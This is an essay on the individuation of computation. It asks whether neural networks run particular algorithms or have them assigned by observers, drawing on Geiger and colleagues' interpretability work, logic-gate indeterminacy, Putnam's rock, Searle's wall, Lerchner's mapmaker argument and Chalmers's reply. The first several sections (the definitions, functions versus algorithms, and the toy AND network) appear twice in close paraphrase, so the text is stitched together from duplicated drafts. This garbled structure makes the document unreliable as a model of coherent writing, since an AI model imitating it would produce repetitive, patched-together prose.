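# Do neural networks run particular algorithms, or do observers assign them? How computations are individuated

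## What it means to say which computation a system performs

The individuation of computation is whatever makes it true that a physical system performs one computation and not another, for instance that a circuit adds two numbers and does not multiply them. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Hilary Putnam gave one of the first influential answers in the 1960s, and much of the debate since then has concerned brains and digital computers. The debate now also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers who study their internals often explain a network's behaviour by claiming that the network runs a particular algorithm.

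*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) claims that a small neural network runs a particular algorithm. The researchers trained the network on a puzzle that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is a row of four objects, treated as two pairs, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is True for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but False for A, B, C, C. The network learned to answer perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. After experimenting on its internal workings, the researchers concluded that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm" that compares the first pair, then the second, then the two results.

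A critic can accept every measurement behind that sentence and still ask what makes it true. The network contains numbers and arithmetic, and none of the numbers is labelled "first pair equal". The researchers had to search for a translation from the numbers into the algorithm's terms that worked. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a translation of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. This may mean that the algorithm comes from whoever chooses the translation. Or perhaps some translations are illegitimate, and the legitimate ones identify something that was already in the network.

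### Systems, functions and algorithms

A physical system is any part of the world whose states change over time, such as a rock, a transistor, a brain or a chip. A computation in the mathematician's sense is abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation defines algorithms and idealised machines, and proves theorems about them, without concern for what they might be made of. A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. Suppose the computation goes from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂ while the system goes from physical state *p*₁ to *p*₂. An account of implementation must specify the conditions under which the physical change counts as a case of the computational one. Being easy to simulate is not enough, since meteorologists and astronomers model rivers and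 planets on computers, and this does not show that rivers or planets compute anything.

Saying what a system computes can mean naming a function or naming an algorithm. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the inputs to the outputs through intermediate values, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore tested their favoured algorithm against two rivals. One works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step. The other stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three algorithms solve the puzzle without error, so no number of the network's answers could distinguish them.

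The two algorithms can give different answers when someone changes their intermediate values. Suppose the input is A, B, C, C, for which the right answer is False, and the first intermediate value is replaced with the one the same algorithm produces on D, D, E, F. In the algorithm that compares both pairs, the new value is "the first pair matches". The second pair, C and C, also matches, so the answer changes to True. In the algorithm that stores the first object, the new value is "D". The last step then compares D with B, finds a mismatch, and still answers False. An algorithmic explanation attributes a network's behaviour to particular steps and intermediate variables, so it has implications for what such changes would do, which a description of inputs and outputs does not.

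According to *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), an algorithm is usually understood as a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. A program *P* has an *f*-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm *A* with size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*)), where the choice of *f* sets how much shorter the description has to be. The paper also considers the view that a network is already an algorithm, with every multiplication as one of its steps, and finds it coherent but at odds with the usual notion. Everyone agrees that the network in the puzzle carries out its own arithmetic, but they dispute whether it also carries out the three-step description, which leaves out nearly all of that arithmetic.

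### What there is inside a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is made of units, often called neurons, and each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activations in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results. It usually then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. No programmer writes down the steps, so we can't find out which algorithm the network runs by reading source code.

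Geiger, Wu and colleagues also give a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical function AND, with 1 for True and 0 for False. From inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ it calculates two activations and an output (the weights here are rounded):

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

*O* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

The answer is True if *O* is greater than zero. For the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, so the answer is correctly False. We intervene on an activation by overwriting it during a run and letting the rest of the arithmetic proceed as usual. If we overwrite *h*₁ with 1.34, the output becomes 0.48 and the answer changes to True.

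The obvious algorithm holds the first input in one place and the second in another, then combines them. Whether this network passes a test for running it depends on where we look for the inputs. Suppose that *h*₁ holds the first input. Then, when the input is (0, 1), replacing the value of *h*₁ with the value it has for (1, 1), which is 0.60, should make the network treat the input as (1, 1) and answer True. But the answer stays False, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26. The test succeeds if we instead look for the first input in the mixture 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ and the second in the mixture −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂. (Geometrically, this rotates the pair of activations by 20 degrees.) Philosophers call the physical state or pattern of activity that carries a value its vehicle, and here each vehicle is spread over both units.

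The weights were the same in both tests and only the translation changed, which is why the researchers write that implementation is always relative to an alignment, which pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. Given an alignment, arithmetic determines whether the network passes the test, regardless of what anyone wants, so I don't think the researchers have conceded the critic's point yet. The open question is what makes one alignment the right one to use.

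## What it means to say which computation a system performs

An account of how computations are individuated explains what makes it true that a physical system performs one computation and not another. Philosophers disagree about what makes a circuit, for instance, an adder rather than a multiplier. Hilary Putnam gave one of the first influential answers in the 1960s, and much of the debate since then has concerned brains and digital computers. The debate now also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers who study the internals of these networks often explain a network's behaviour by claiming that it runs a particular algorithm.

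In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) claim that a small neural network runs a particular algorithm. They trained the network on a puzzle that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is a row of two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. AABB and ABCD are therefore True, while ABCC is False. The network answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. After experimenting on its internals, the researchers concluded that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", which compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then the two results.

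A critic can accept every measurement behind that sentence and still ask what makes it true. The network contains numbers and arithmetic, and none of the numbers is labelled "first pair equal". The researchers had to search for a translation from the numbers into the algorithm's terms that worked. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a translation of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. Perhaps, then, the algorithm comes from the translator, or perhaps only some translations are legitimate and those identify something that was already in the network.

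### Systems, functions and algorithms

A physical system is any part of the world whose states change over time, such as a rock, a transistor, a brain or a chip. A computation in the mathematician's sense is abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the mathematical theory of computation deals with algorithms and idealised machines without concern for what they might be made of. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation it carries out. Suppose a computation goes from state *s*₁ to state *s*₂ while a system goes from physical state *p*₁ to *p*₂. An account of implementation must specify the conditions under which the physical change counts as a case of the abstract one. Scientists can simulate rivers and planets on computers, but it does not follow that a river or a planet computes anything.

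"What the system computes" can mean a function, which pairs inputs with outputs, or an algorithm, which is a procedure for getting from input to output through intermediate values. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested their favoured algorithm against two rivals. One rival computes only whether the first pair matches and does everything else in the last step. The other stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three algorithms solve the puzzle without error, so we couldn't tell them apart from the network's answers, however many we collected.

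The two algorithms can give different outputs when someone changes their intermediate values. For the input A, B, C, C, the right answer is False. Suppose someone runs the same algorithm on D, D, E, F and copies its first intermediate value into the original run. In the algorithm that compares both pairs, the copied value is "the first pair matches". The second pair, C and C, also matches, so the answer changes to True. In the algorithm that stores the first object, the copied value is "D". The last step then compares D with B, finds a mismatch, and still gives False. An algorithmic explanation attributes a network's behaviour to particular steps and intermediate variables, so unlike a description of inputs and outputs, it implies how changing those variables would affect the output.

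An algorithm is usually understood as a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) finds it coherent, but at odds with this usual notion, to say that a network already is an algorithm with every multiplication as one of its steps. The paper defines a program *P* as having an *f*-succinct algorithm if *P* implements some algorithm *A* with size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*)), where the choice of *f* sets how much shorter the description has to be. The dispute about the network in the puzzle is over the three-step description, which leaves out nearly all of the arithmetic that everyone agrees the network carries out.

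### What there is inside a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results. It usually then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. No programmer writes down the steps, so we can't find out which algorithm the trained network runs by reading its source code.

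Geiger, Wu and colleagues also give a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical function AND, with 1 for True and 0 for False. From inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ it calculates two activations and an output (with weights rounded here):

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

*O* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

The answer is True if *O* is greater than zero. For the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and *O* is −1.2, so the answer is correctly False. Intervening on an activation means overwriting it in the middle of a run and letting the rest of the arithmetic continue as usual. Overwriting *h*₁ with 1.34 raises *O* to 0.48, which changes the answer to True.

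The obvious algorithm holds the first input in one place and the second in another, then combines them. If this network runs that algorithm and *h*₁ holds the first input, then pasting in the value that *h*₁ has for the input (1, 1), which is 0.60, should turn the answer for (0, 1) into True. The answer stays False, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26. But the same test succeeds if we instead take the first input to be held in a mixture of the two activations, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂, and the second in the mixture −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂. (This rotates the pair of activations by 20 degrees.) Philosophers use the word vehicle for the physical state or pattern of activity that carries a value, and here each vehicle spreads over both units.

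The weights were the same in both tests and only the translation changed. This is why the researchers write that implementation is always relative to an alignment, a pairing of the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. Once an alignment is given, whether the network passes the test doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so this relativity does not yet concede the critic's point. Whether anything makes one alignment the right one is still an open question.

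### One gate, two functions

A much simpler device raises the same difficulty. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electrical gate, G, with two inputs and one output. Voltages between 0.2 and 0.7 V count as low, and those between 1.0 and 1.5 V count as high. The gate's output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

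| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is True | If high is False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high voltage counts as True, the gate computes AND, because the output is True only if both inputs are. If high voltage counts as False, the same gate computes OR, because the output is True if at least one input is. Nothing about the voltages favours either reading. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. Computational indeterminacy means that a system's physical workings do not determine which function it computes.

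Two limits on the result matter for what follows. Some functions survive the swap. NOT turns True into False and False into True, and exchanging the labels gives back the same table, so a NOT gate has no such ambiguity, and neither has any circuit that consists only of gates with this property. Nor can an observer choose the voltage table at will. Fresco and colleagues treat that table as a scientific hypothesis about the gate, which measurements can refute, and they warn that an arbitrary choice would lead straight to the view that every system computes everything. (Arguments to that effect go by the name of triviality arguments.)

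The answer that G computes "AND or OR" is true and predicts the voltages but, as they observe, it is less informative than "AND" or "OR" alone. A neuroscientist who settled for it would give up too early, because the neighbouring structures may show which of the two functions explains the animal's behaviour.

### Grouping and labelling

The gate G comes with its voltages already sorted into low and high. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2021), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that this sorting is a separate source of indeterminacy. Grouping is the choice of which physical states count as the same computational state. Labelling is the choice of what each grouped state stands for, such as 0 or 1. (Their own terms are "functional" and "interpretative" indeterminacy.)

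They illustrate grouping with a device that has three voltage ranges: low (0–3 V), middle (4–6 V) and high (7–10 V). In the table below, the rows give one input, the columns give the other, and the cells give the output.

| | high | middle | low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **high** | middle | high | high |
| **middle** | high | middle | middle |
| **low** | high | middle | low |

If we group middle with low and take high as True, the output is True when exactly one input is True, so the device computes XOR ("exclusive or"). If we instead group middle with high and take the combined range as True, the device computes OR. Getting from one of these functions to the other requires regrouping the states, because swapping the labels True and False only turns OR into AND and XOR into its opposite, a test of whether the inputs agree. Not every grouping gives a function, though. If we grouped high with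 low, two inputs in that combined state would sometimes give a middle output (high with high) and sometimes not (low with low), so the grouped inputs would not determine the output.

Relabelling can change which arithmetic operation a machine performs, as well as which logical one. A machine that adds gives 5 for inputs 2 and 3. If each quantity *x* instead stands for 2 to the power *x*, the inputs stand for 4 and 8, the output stands for 32, and the machine multiplies. Slide rules work on the same principle. The user adds two lengths and reads the result as a product on a logarithmic scale.

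The choices of how to group and label states also arise inside networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a small network by hand for the puzzle about pairs. One of its units holds the first input minus the second, or zero if that is negative, and the unit beside it does the subtraction the other way round. The two activations are equal exactly when the inputs match. Finding the variable "same or different" in these units requires grouping many combinations of activations together. Activations of 0.3 and 0 count as "different", as do 0 and 2 and infinitely many other combinations. The labels can vary too. If "same" and "different" are exchanged for both pairs, the last step works as before, since two relations agree exactly when their opposites agree. Whether the result is a new algorithm or the old one under other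 names depends on how algorithms are individuated. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that there is always at least as much indeterminacy among algorithms as among functions, because several algorithms can compute the same function.

### Four things that "observer-relative" can mean

Examples like these lead people to say that computation is relative to an observer. This can mean at least four things, which have very different consequences for the researcher who says that a network compares two pairs.

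**Whether a description of the computation is true depends on someone's assignment.** On this view, the gate computes AND for a person who reads high voltage as True and OR for a person who reads it as False, and neither can be mistaken. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues for this view from the AND/OR case, on the grounds that the gate stays the same while the interpretation changes, so the function depends on the mapping an observer uses. Only this view makes computation observer-relative in the strict sense, in which a description is true only given someone's assignment of states or meanings, and nothing in the system, its history or its surroundings makes that assignment correct. The gate example shows only that the voltages inside the gate don't determine the labels. A further argument is needed to show that nothing outside the gate determines them.

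**The truth depends on environment or history.** Suppose that two sensors on a lift each send G a high voltage when their door is shut, and that the lift moves only when G's output is high. It is natural to say that G computes AND here, because the lift moves only when both doors are shut. Now suppose G is in a fire alarm whose detectors send a low voltage when they sense smoke, and the bell rings when G's output is low. One detector is enough to ring the bell, so OR seems the right description. The difference lies in the wiring outside the gate, not in how anyone interprets it. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper on whether consciousness could be computational, Ma and Kanai (2026) insist on the same distinction between causal relations to an environment and an interpreter's stipulation, but they leave open whether the environment helps to individuate computations.

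**Several descriptions are true at once.** The device with three ranges may compute both XOR and OR. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this worrying. Ma and Kanai draw a comparison with the heart, which is a pump, an endocrine organ and an electrical oscillator, and observers don't create any of these roles. Descriptions can also differ only in detail. A program that trains a network may run stochastic gradient descent, a general method for adjusting weights in small steps, and also run Adam, a particular version of that method, at a particular learning rate. A claim that a network compares two pairs could likewise be true without being the only true account of what the network does.

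**Interests determine which true description people use.** An engineer who wants to detect a disagreement between two signals will call the three-range device an XOR gate, while one who wants to detect any signal will call it an OR gate. This choice is interest-relative because it depends on the engineer's purpose, but it assumes that both descriptions were already true. Some philosophers go further and hold that computation itself depends partly on the perspective from which someone explains a system. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, argues that versions of this view either reduce to accounts that need no perspectives or are implausible. We can distinguish the two claims by considering a description that nobody has a use for. If it is true anyway, interests only affect which true description people choose, but if it becomes true when somebody takes an interest in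 it, computation is observer-relative in the strict sense.

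## The view that observers assign computations

There are two arguments that computation is observer-relative, and writers often conflate them. The triviality argument is that almost every system fits almost every computation, so saying that a system performs a particular one tells us nothing distinctive about it. The syntax argument is that computing means manipulating symbols, and being a symbol is not a physical property, so someone would have to assign a computation to a system even if only one fitted it. Stricter rules about what counts as a fit could defeat the triviality argument without affecting the syntax argument.

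### Putnam's rock

In the 1960s Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states. He later turned against the idea, and in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. His argument implies, for example, that a rock implements an automaton with two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A. If this automaton starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B.

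Suppose we watch the rock for four minutes. Its atoms vibrate, its temperature drifts, and light and gravity reach it from changing surroundings. Putnam assumed that an object under such influences never returns to exactly the same total physical state. The rock's physical conditions in the four minutes are therefore all different, and we can call them *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄. Let *a* be the state of being in *s*₁ or *s*₃, and *b* be the state of being in *s*₂ or *s*₄. The rock is then in *a* for the first minute, *b* for the second, *a* for the third and *b* for the fourth. If *a* counts as A and *b* as B, the rock has run through A, B, A, B.

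Putnam also required each change to follow from the laws of physics. He argued that it does, because the rock's condition in one minute, together with everything that reaches it from outside, determines its condition in the next. Whenever the rock was in *a* and the run continued, its move to *b* followed from those laws. The same four minutes fit other automata just as well, such as one that goes from A to B to C and then stays in C.

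| Minute | Physical condition | Automaton that alternates | Automaton that stays in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*₁ | A | A |
| 2 | *s*₂ | B | B |
| 3 | *s*₃ | A | C |
| 4 | *s*₄ | B | C |

The method works only if the rock is never in the same condition twice. If *s*₁ and *s*₃ were the same condition, that condition would have to count as both A and C in the last column.

These automata have no inputs or outputs. For systems that do, Putnam made a weaker claim: a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Even this claim would be a problem for research on networks. The three algorithms for the puzzle about pairs of objects all give the same answers, so by Putnam's standard a network that gives those answers runs all three, and no experiment on its internals could favour one.

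This argument assumes that any mapping counts, even one that groups unrelated physical conditions together after the event, and that only the actual run matters. But an automaton's rule also covers cases that never arise. If someone had warmed the rock slightly in the third minute, it would have been in a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*, and the mapping implies nothing about what would have come next. By contrast, the translation that worked for the small AND network gives a prediction for every input and for every value that a researcher might paste in from another input, and any of those predictions could have turned out wrong.

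In his reply to Putnam, discussed in the next section, David Chalmers rejects the premise that only the actual run matters. But the premise that any mapping counts can cause trouble by itself. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about translations of unlimited complexity covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore ask which mappings we should admit, even among those that are correct about cases that didn't occur.

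Even if the triviality argument succeeded, it would not show that computation is observer-relative in the strict sense, because the rock would run both automata in the table whether or not anyone ever grouped its states. The claim that the network compares the two pairs would be true but uninformative, since the rival claims about the network would also be true, and all of them would be true of a doorstop too. To conclude that computation is observer-relative, we would also have to assume that a system really performs only one computation and that an observer has to pick it.

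### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If the wall was big enough, he added, it was implementing every program, including any that the brain runs. He didn't say how to find the pattern, and the claim seems to need the same two premises as Putnam's. WordStar responds differently to different keys. A record of the molecules' actual movements might match one history of keystrokes, but it wouldn't show that the wall would have responded correctly to a different one.

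Searle relied little on the wall example. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude it, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states, or by requiring a mechanism that people can program and control. But he held that such restrictions would not help with the deeper problem that "syntax is essentially an observer relative notion". He repeated this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), and the philosopher Preston notes that Searle considered the syntax argument more fundamental than the wall argument.

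Searle's syntax argument is easy to confuse with his wall argument. *Searle's Argument*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, derives the conclusion that syntax is not intrinsic to physics from the premise that anything can be viewed as a manipulator of symbols. If the syntax argument did depend on that premise, a tighter definition of computation would defeat both arguments.

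### Why Searle thinks symbols are not physical

The syntax argument begins with Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape and moves the tape left or right, according to a list of instructions. Someone who opens a computer finds only voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. The engineers could have used water pipes instead, or even pigeons that peck in the right order. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, but Searle argued that something is a carburettor because of its physical effect, whereas something is a computer because someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states. On his view, a computer's physics matters only so far as it permits this assignment. He wrote that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics."

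One reply is that we can break a computation down until nothing in it needs an interpreter. A machine multiplies 6 by 8 by adding, it adds by operating on binary digits, and at the lowest level it only flips switches between 0 and 1. Searle answered that if multiplication depends on an interpretation, so do the 0s and 1s, because the circuit contains only voltages. His argument therefore applies as much to the additions and multiplications that researchers take for granted in a neural network as to any algorithm they claim to find there.

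He conceded, however, that scientists might discover a pattern of events in the brain with the same structure as a running text editor. He denied only that they could discover that the brain was functioning as a text editor. Similarly, explorers might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used or regarded it as one.

Searle could therefore accept every measurement of the puzzle network and describe the result as a pattern, but he would deny that the network computes whether the first pair matches unless somebody interprets it that way. He thought that users of commercial computers supply the interpretation. But users of the puzzle network interpret only its inputs and answers, and nobody had treated any internal state as "the first pair matches" before researchers looked for one. Searle's view seems to imply that the network did not compare the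 pairs until then. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that researchers searching for a variable can be wrong about where it is. In the AND network, the assumption that *h*₁ held the first input failed the test, and deciding to regard *h*₁ as the first input would not have changed the result.

The pattern may be all that an algorithmic explanation needs. Searle disagreed, because he held that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the material that implements it. He recognised that this sounds odd to anyone who uses computers. We say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor and not another, and this looks like an ordinary causal explanation. Searle thought such explanations draw on the programmer's intentions. He compared them to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Without a programmer,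 he thought, we can infer from a pattern only that something caused it, and use its earlier stages to predict later ones.

He supported this with the example of a typewriter. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. The example is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour, but it does not show that a program can never be part of a causal explanation. A carburettor has no causal powers beyond those of its parts and the fuel and air that pass through them, yet we can explain why an engine runs by mentioning its carburettor. No programmer intended the steps that a trained network goes through, either. If overwriting some activations changes the network's answer exactly as a change to "the first pair matches" would, then the pattern supports predictions about interventions as well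 as about the next stage of an undisturbed run, which is much of what we ordinarily want from a causal explanation.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner 2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, presents a newer version of the syntax argument. It starts from the standard picture of implementation, in which a mapping *f* connects each physical state *p* to an abstract state *A*. The system implements the computation if the mapping always leads to the state that the computation's rules require.

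Lerchner argues that *A* and *f* both come from an agent. In his view, *A* is a concept, such as "red", that the agent forms by extracting what many experiences have in common. The mapping *f* is the agent's mental association between that concept and a physical token. He concludes that *f* cannot be inside the machine, and that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". He prefers "mapmaker" to "observer" because "observer" sounds passive, whereas this agent has to form the concepts and assign the symbols.

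The argument depends on a distinction between discretisation and alphabetisation. Discretisation is a physical process in which a system settles into a stable state, as when a transistor holds at 5 V. Alphabetisation is assigning such states to a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. Lerchner holds that physics can supply stable states but never an alphabet. In alphabetisation as he describes it, the mapmaker groups many slightly different physical states under one symbol and decides which symbol it is.

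He thinks that neural networks are no exception, although people often describe their activations as continuous. Digital hardware stores each activation as a floating-point number, one of a finite set of bit patterns. His point would also apply to analogue chips, because anyone who identifies a pattern of charge as a "hidden state" has already alphabetised it. If this is right, a claim that a network runs an algorithm already depends on a mapmaker before any researcher chooses an alignment.

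Lerchner illustrates the point with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. The sequence represents a melody under one key, the same melody backwards under another, and stock prices under a third. It represents noise if someone defines the symbols at a different granularity. The voltages provide no reason to prefer one key over another.

Reading the voltages as prices instead of pitches changes what they are about, but need not change the algorithm. A program that sorts numbers can go through the same steps in either case. Changing the granularity regroups the states, which can change the computation. But Lerchner's device, like Putnam's rock, has no inputs and only one run, so little rules out a bad grouping. A neural network responds to many inputs, and its later layers may respond to some differences in activation and not to others.

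### What follows for consciousness

Lerchner argues that running an algorithm cannot make a machine conscious. He thinks that computation exists only for an agent who already has experiences and concepts, so consciousness must come before computation. Many philosophers instead expect physics to give rise to computation and computation to give rise to consciousness. Lerchner adds that a chip can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution.

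*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds three conditions that it leaves underspecified. Alex Bogdan, in *Respectful Skepticism About Strong Impossibility Claims in The Abstraction Fallacy*, objects that Lerchner builds consciousness into what it is to have a concept, and so risks settling the matter by definition. Lerchner's paper contains an answer to this, which is that a clustering algorithm can find the centre of a group of similar data points, but without an experience of red the cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers. Bogdan would presumably say that this repeats the disputed premise.

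Another worry is that the mapmaker is a homunculus, a little interpreter in the head whose own abilities would need explaining. Lerchner replies that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. The organism does not choose how to divide up the world, and nothing inside it has to read the states. This reply makes it harder to treat machines differently. If an animal's physical organisation can produce discrete states that need no outside interpreter, we need to know why a machine's cannot. Lerchner answers that the animal has experiences and the machine has none, but this assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a machine could have experiences.

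Lerchner's conclusion also does not follow from the premise that every computational description needs a describer. The thing described can exist without one, as a mountain exists without a mapmaker. Philosophers who think that consciousness depends on computation usually mean that it depends on the causal organisation that a computational description picks out. Lerchner must therefore show that no organisation of the relevant kind exists apart from the description, so the argument depends on the disputed question of what individuates computations.

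### How digital hardware keeps its voltages apart

Lerchner's example of a small voltage change shows where the argument goes wrong about grouping. He observes that when a voltage in a machine rises from 2.0 to 2.1 V, a real physical event takes place, but the computation doesn't change. He explains this by saying that the mapmaker has treated both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the causal dynamics of the computation depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules, not on the machine's physics.

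Engineers did choose which voltages would count as the same, but they then built hardware that responds to those voltages in the same way. In TTL, a long-established family of 5-volt logic chips, a gate must respond to any input above 2.0 V as high and any below 0.8 V as low. Its output must be at least 2.4 V when high and at most 0.4 V when low. Because the output limits are stricter than the input limits, each gate removes noise from the signal it receives. If noise lowers a high signal to 2.1 V, the next gate still produces an output in the proper range, just as it would for 3 V.

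The difference between 2.0 and 2.1 V therefore has no effect on later gates, and this would be true even if no one understood the circuit. Choosing a different grouping of voltages would not make that grouping fit the circuit's behavior. An engineer who declared 2.05 V the boundary between 0 and 1 would wrongly expect the two voltages to affect later gates differently.

The fact that someone chose how to divide up the voltages does not show that a computation is observer-relative. A town council chooses where to build a bridge, but once the bridge exists, its location does not depend on what the council thinks. Likewise, engineers made a choice when they designed the chip, but the result is a physical fact about the chip. Lerchner comes close to conceding this when he writes that alphabetisation is "baked into the silicon architecture itself". If so, at least part of the assignment is in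 the machine.

He could reply that the hardware only sorts voltages into separate ranges, and that nothing in it makes a high voltage a 1. He would be right about the labels. The gate keeps its voltage ranges apart equally well whether we read it as computing AND or OR, so good engineering determines how the voltages are grouped but not which group counts as 1. Something outside the gate might still determine the labels, as in the examples of the lift and the fire alarm.

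Much of an algorithmic explanation does not depend on the labels. To say that a network compares the first pair, a researcher needs to find a state that varies with whether the pair matches, and later steps that use that state. Both facts still hold if we write 0 for "match" instead of 1, and if the network has no such state, relabeling cannot supply one.

### Choices of states, boundaries and mappings

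Bishop and Nasuto, in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against the suggestion that physical mechanisms can do the mapmaker's job. They argue that anyone who attributes a computation to a system must choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends, and how to map its states to the computation, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these choices. They agree that requiring an explanatory computational model to map onto the underlying mechanism excludes bad models, but they think this only ensures that "the map is well drawn".

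They also argue from the fact that two physically different systems can perform the same computation. The computation must then be an abstract type that includes both systems, and they hold that a mapmaker has to identify its members. But the same is true of types that nobody considers observer-relative. Vinegar and battery fluid, for example, are both acids. Chemists defined the category and have to test what belongs to it, but whether the liquid in an unlabelled bottle is an acid does not depend on them.

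The choice of boundaries affects what we say a system computes. If the AND network includes the final comparison of *O* with zero, it computes AND. If the user makes that comparison, the network computes only a number, which the user converts into True or False. Each description can be correct for the system it describes, and the choice between them depends only on which system someone wants to explain.

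Bishop and Nasuto's point is strongest when applied to the choice of states inside a network. Engineers design chips to keep high voltages separate from low ones, so a stored activation of 0.3 stays 0.3, but no engineer designed a trained network to keep "same" separate from "different". In the hand-built network for the puzzle, the activation pairs (0.3, 0) and (0, 2) both count as "different", and a researcher needs a reason to group them. If the later layers give the same answer for either pair, with everything else held constant, the grouping has the kind of support that the voltage ranges have in a chip. If the answers differ, the researcher has grouped states that function differently in the network. Either could be true of a trained network, and we can't determine which from the hardware's design.

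## The view that causal structure fixes the computation

The activation pairs (0.3, 0) and (0, 2) belong in one group if a network's later layers treat them alike. Some philosophers generalize this idea and hold that a system implements a computation when its internal causes and effects have the same structure as the computation's steps, whether or not anyone interprets the system. David Chalmers developed an influential version of this account in the 1990s, partly in reply to Putnam's argument about the rock.

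Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam had matched the automaton to only one run. He accepted that the rock is never in the same total state twice. He also did not object to artificial states such as "in *s*₁ or *s*₃", because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

### Runs that did not happen

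Chalmers holds that a system follows the rule "A leads to B" only if any state that counts as A would lead to a state that counts as B, however the system got into the first state. The rock fails this test even for the changes it actually went through, because slightly different weather might have left it in a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*.

Putnam argued that each change in the rock's state followed from the laws of physics, given everything that reached the rock from outside. Chalmers points out that this includes whatever reaches the rock during the next minute. Specifying those influences in advance comes close to specifying the next state itself, so Putnam's argument does not show that being in *a* reliably leads to *b*.

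The rock also fails for states that the automaton never enters. Suppose we add a state D, which leads to A, to the automaton that alternates between A and B. A run that starts in A never reaches D, so Putnam's method assigns no physical condition to D. We could choose one, such as the rock being at 500 °C, but we would have no reason to think that the rock would next go into *s*₁ or *s*₃. Chalmers says Putnam matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one run.

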